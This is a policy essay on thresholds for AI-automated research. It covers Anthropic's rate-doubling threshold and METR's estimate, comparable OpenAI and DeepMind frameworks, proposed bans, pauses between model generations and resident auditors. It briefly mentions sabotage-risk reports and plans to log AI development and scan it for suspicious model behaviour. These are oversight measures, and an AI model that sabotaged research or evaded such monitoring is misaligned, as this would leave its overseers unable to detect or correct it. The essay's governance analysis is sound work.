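Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so METR's estimate of about two had practical consequences. The evidence doesn't suggest that AI research works differently beyond that point, but a threshold can still be useful. A driver's risk of crashing rises with every drink, and countries still set a legal limit because drivers and police need to know what counts as an offence. The limit works because police can measure alcohol at the roadside, usually before a crash. A threshold for AI research likewise has to be one that people can detect in time to respond.

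### Anthropic's threshold

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated AI research. The first depends on ability and is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second depends on the rate of progress and is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the baseline rate of improvement in AI capabilities, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

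Progress counts as a doubling only if it is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest pace the company has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain. If compute still only tripled, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold.

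In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained in April that readers could have taken the threshold's earlier wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, whereas it meant doubling the rate of progress. On Cotra's assumptions, with software normally providing half of progress, doubling research labour would make overall progress only about 21 per cent faster.

Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and outside review of its risk reports. It had launched the security projects by April 2026. The company would delay development if it both lacked a strong case that it had contained catastrophic risk and had clear evidence that no competitor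 would soon match its model.

### From "not yet" to "met"

By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the threshold. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said such judgements were becoming more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

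In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR examined the public report and a private version. It found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could explain the difference. METR's criticism shows that readers of the public report could not have judged how close Anthropic was to doubling its rate of progress, though it doesn't prove that the rate had already doubled in August.

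METR's later estimate was close to a doubling, but so uncertain that the true pace could have been on either side of the threshold. Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, nevertheless read METR's report and Anthropic's policy together as implying that the company had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic changed its position within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two versions of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares. In the earlier version, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the next, filed on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day before that filing, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

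Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. The rate of progress also depends on staff, compute and earlier discoveries, so it's awkward to ask whether one model has crossed a threshold for it. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* ("Anthropic has raised the alarm about AI able to improve itself") adds that the November change reflected the company's reassessment of what its future systems might do, and not necessarily a new technical discovery.

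### Why expectations count

It makes sense for a threshold to count expected acceleration because safety measures take time. Suppose the pace of progress in successive half-years is 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4 times its old average, and a company wants to finish a six-month security programme before the half-year in which the pace passes 2. The company has to start the programme when its latest figure is 1.1, which is hard to distinguish from no acceleration. If it waits for a half-year that averages more than 2, it will finish the programme a year late.

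The drawback is that outsiders can't check a company's expectation. The company could declare the threshold met early to seem responsible, or delay the declaration by forecasting less progress. Publishing the forecast would help, because others could compare it with the next model's results.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has long worried about the same feedback loop. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes the company's 2023 Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, which warned that a "concentrated burst of capability gains" could come too fast for people to react. The warning doesn't explain how to tell when such a burst has begun.

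OpenAI's April 2025 revision was more specific. A model reached the "High" level for self-improvement if it helped every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. It reached "Critical" if it amounted to a superhuman research scientist, or if it cut the time for a generation of improvement to a fifth of its 2024 length and sustained that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework also had separate levels for accelerating AI progress and for automating research.

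| Threshold | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI could replace all research staff | Ability, at a limited cost |
| Anthropic: twice the baseline rate of progress | Rate, observed or expected |
| OpenAI, 2025: "High" | Ability as a research assistant |
| OpenAI, 2025: "Critical" | Superhuman ability, or five times the 2024 rate |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: acceleration | Rate, compared with the past |
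| Google DeepMind, 2025: automation | Ability to do a whole research team's work |
| Sarma and colleagues' suggestion for governments | Share of research automated (over 50%) |

OpenAI's requirement that the faster pace last for several months guards against a false alarm, but AI keeps advancing during the wait. If AI progresses at five times the 2024 rate, three months of confirmation allow as much progress as 15 months at the old pace. Anthropic's twofold threshold would be reached earlier, but a twofold change is harder to measure than a fivefold one.

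### Banning a matter of degree

Some politicians want to ban the most dangerous systems rather than wait for companies to report them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would ban superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Banning precursors would allow the government to act early, without having to recognise superintelligence itself in time. But the listed traits must not be ones found in AI that legislators want to keep legal. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

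Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The ban's scope would depend on how it defined the term. A ban using Ord's broad definition would cover ordinary coding assistants. Anthropic's definition requires a system to work autonomously, so a company could avoid a ban that used it by having people do a small part of the work.

That small part may make little difference to the pace. In the earlier example of Amdahl's law, a ban on full automation would still allow a 50-fold speed-up and prevent only the last doubling.

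Limiting AI's share of the work would avoid this loophole, but legislators would have to decide how to measure the share. Anthropic would be far above a 50 per cent limit if the measure were the share of its code that AI writes, but well below it if the measure were the share of its research that AI completes with only high-level supervision.

### Limiting the rate

Legislators could instead regulate how quickly companies build one model with the help of another. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, defended such a "speed limit" in December 2026. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days after training one model before using it to train the next. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for frontier models.

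The table shows the most generations a company could complete in a year, if it started each model only after the pause.

| Time to build a model | No pause | 14-day pause | 60-day pause | 90-day pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

Requiring a 14-day pause between models has little effect while each model takes three months to build, but it cuts the number of models by two-thirds if each takes a week. The rule therefore has more effect as models are built faster, and nobody has to decide when an intelligence explosion has started.

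Requiring a pause between AI generations has two weaknesses. A pause limits the number of generations but not how much AI improves in each one, so a company could make each improvement larger. A company could also keep improving a model after its main training run, which Chan and colleagues mention as a possible way around long training times. A law would have to define how large a change makes a new model, and Rediff notes that inspectors would need a way to verify the pause. Ord's proposal that companies report their generation times would provide some of the necessary information.

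Chan and colleagues also suggest that policymakers consider limits on how much capabilities can increase within a given period. A monthly cap would address the problem of larger steps, but only for abilities that someone can measure. Its effect would also depend on the scale used. If the law allowed 1.5 points a month on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a company could still make gains equivalent to doubling its training compute every three months, indefinitely. Such a cap would prevent sustained acceleration on the index but allow very fast exponential growth in efficiency.

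### Seeing inside the companies

These limits all need better data to work well. Chan and colleagues argue that existing reporting laws either cover AI research inside companies poorly or don't specify what companies must report. They want policymakers to consider requiring standard reports to governments and auditors. The reports could include the figures that Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish, and evidence of how much compute, data and slow training runs hold research back. Companies could also show whether people are still in control by reporting how they decide to use AI more widely in research, how they oversee it in high-stakes decisions, and any incidents.

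Policymakers could also place outside auditors in the companies. Sellitto said Anthropic was working with the consultancy Accenture and with METR on this, and compared the auditors to the supervisors who work inside banks.

Gradual monitoring still involves thresholds. Chan and colleagues think the strongest requirements are most justified for companies that are at the frontier of AI research ability or above some meaningful level of it, so someone still has to decide which companies qualify. But misclassifying a company near that threshold does less harm than failing to stop a dangerous project in time. Chan and colleagues also warn that badly designed powers to slow research could let a government hold back every company except one it favours.

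### Fixed lines or flexible ones

The best reason for a fixed line is that the people who must obey it may later have strong reasons not to. If a rule requires a company to stop at a stated point, the company has less room to argue when stopping would cost it money, and employees, investors and regulators have something definite to enforce.

Anthropic's policy once required the company to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that its AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026, and a board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic argues that if one company pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

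That is a serious argument against unilateral pledges, but a weaker one against laws that bind every company. It also shows that voluntary thresholds are weak, since a company can move one as it gets close. Anthropic itself wants governments to eventually require measures such as testing and the speed limit, and to have the power to pause training.

Writing a threshold into law would not make it easier to tell when it has been crossed. Anthropic and METR both had far better information than most regulators have, but when they looked for a doubling in the second half of 2026, they could not tell from observation exactly when it happened. If a strict rule depends on one uncertain number, a company may spend months disputing the number while its research speeds up.

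Several smaller steps would make those disputes less important. Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding consequences. A law might, for example, require monthly reports from every frontier company, bring in resident auditors when progress reached 1.25 times its old rate, and lengthen the pause between models at 1.5 times. Auditors would then already be working inside the company when it had to decide whether progress had doubled.
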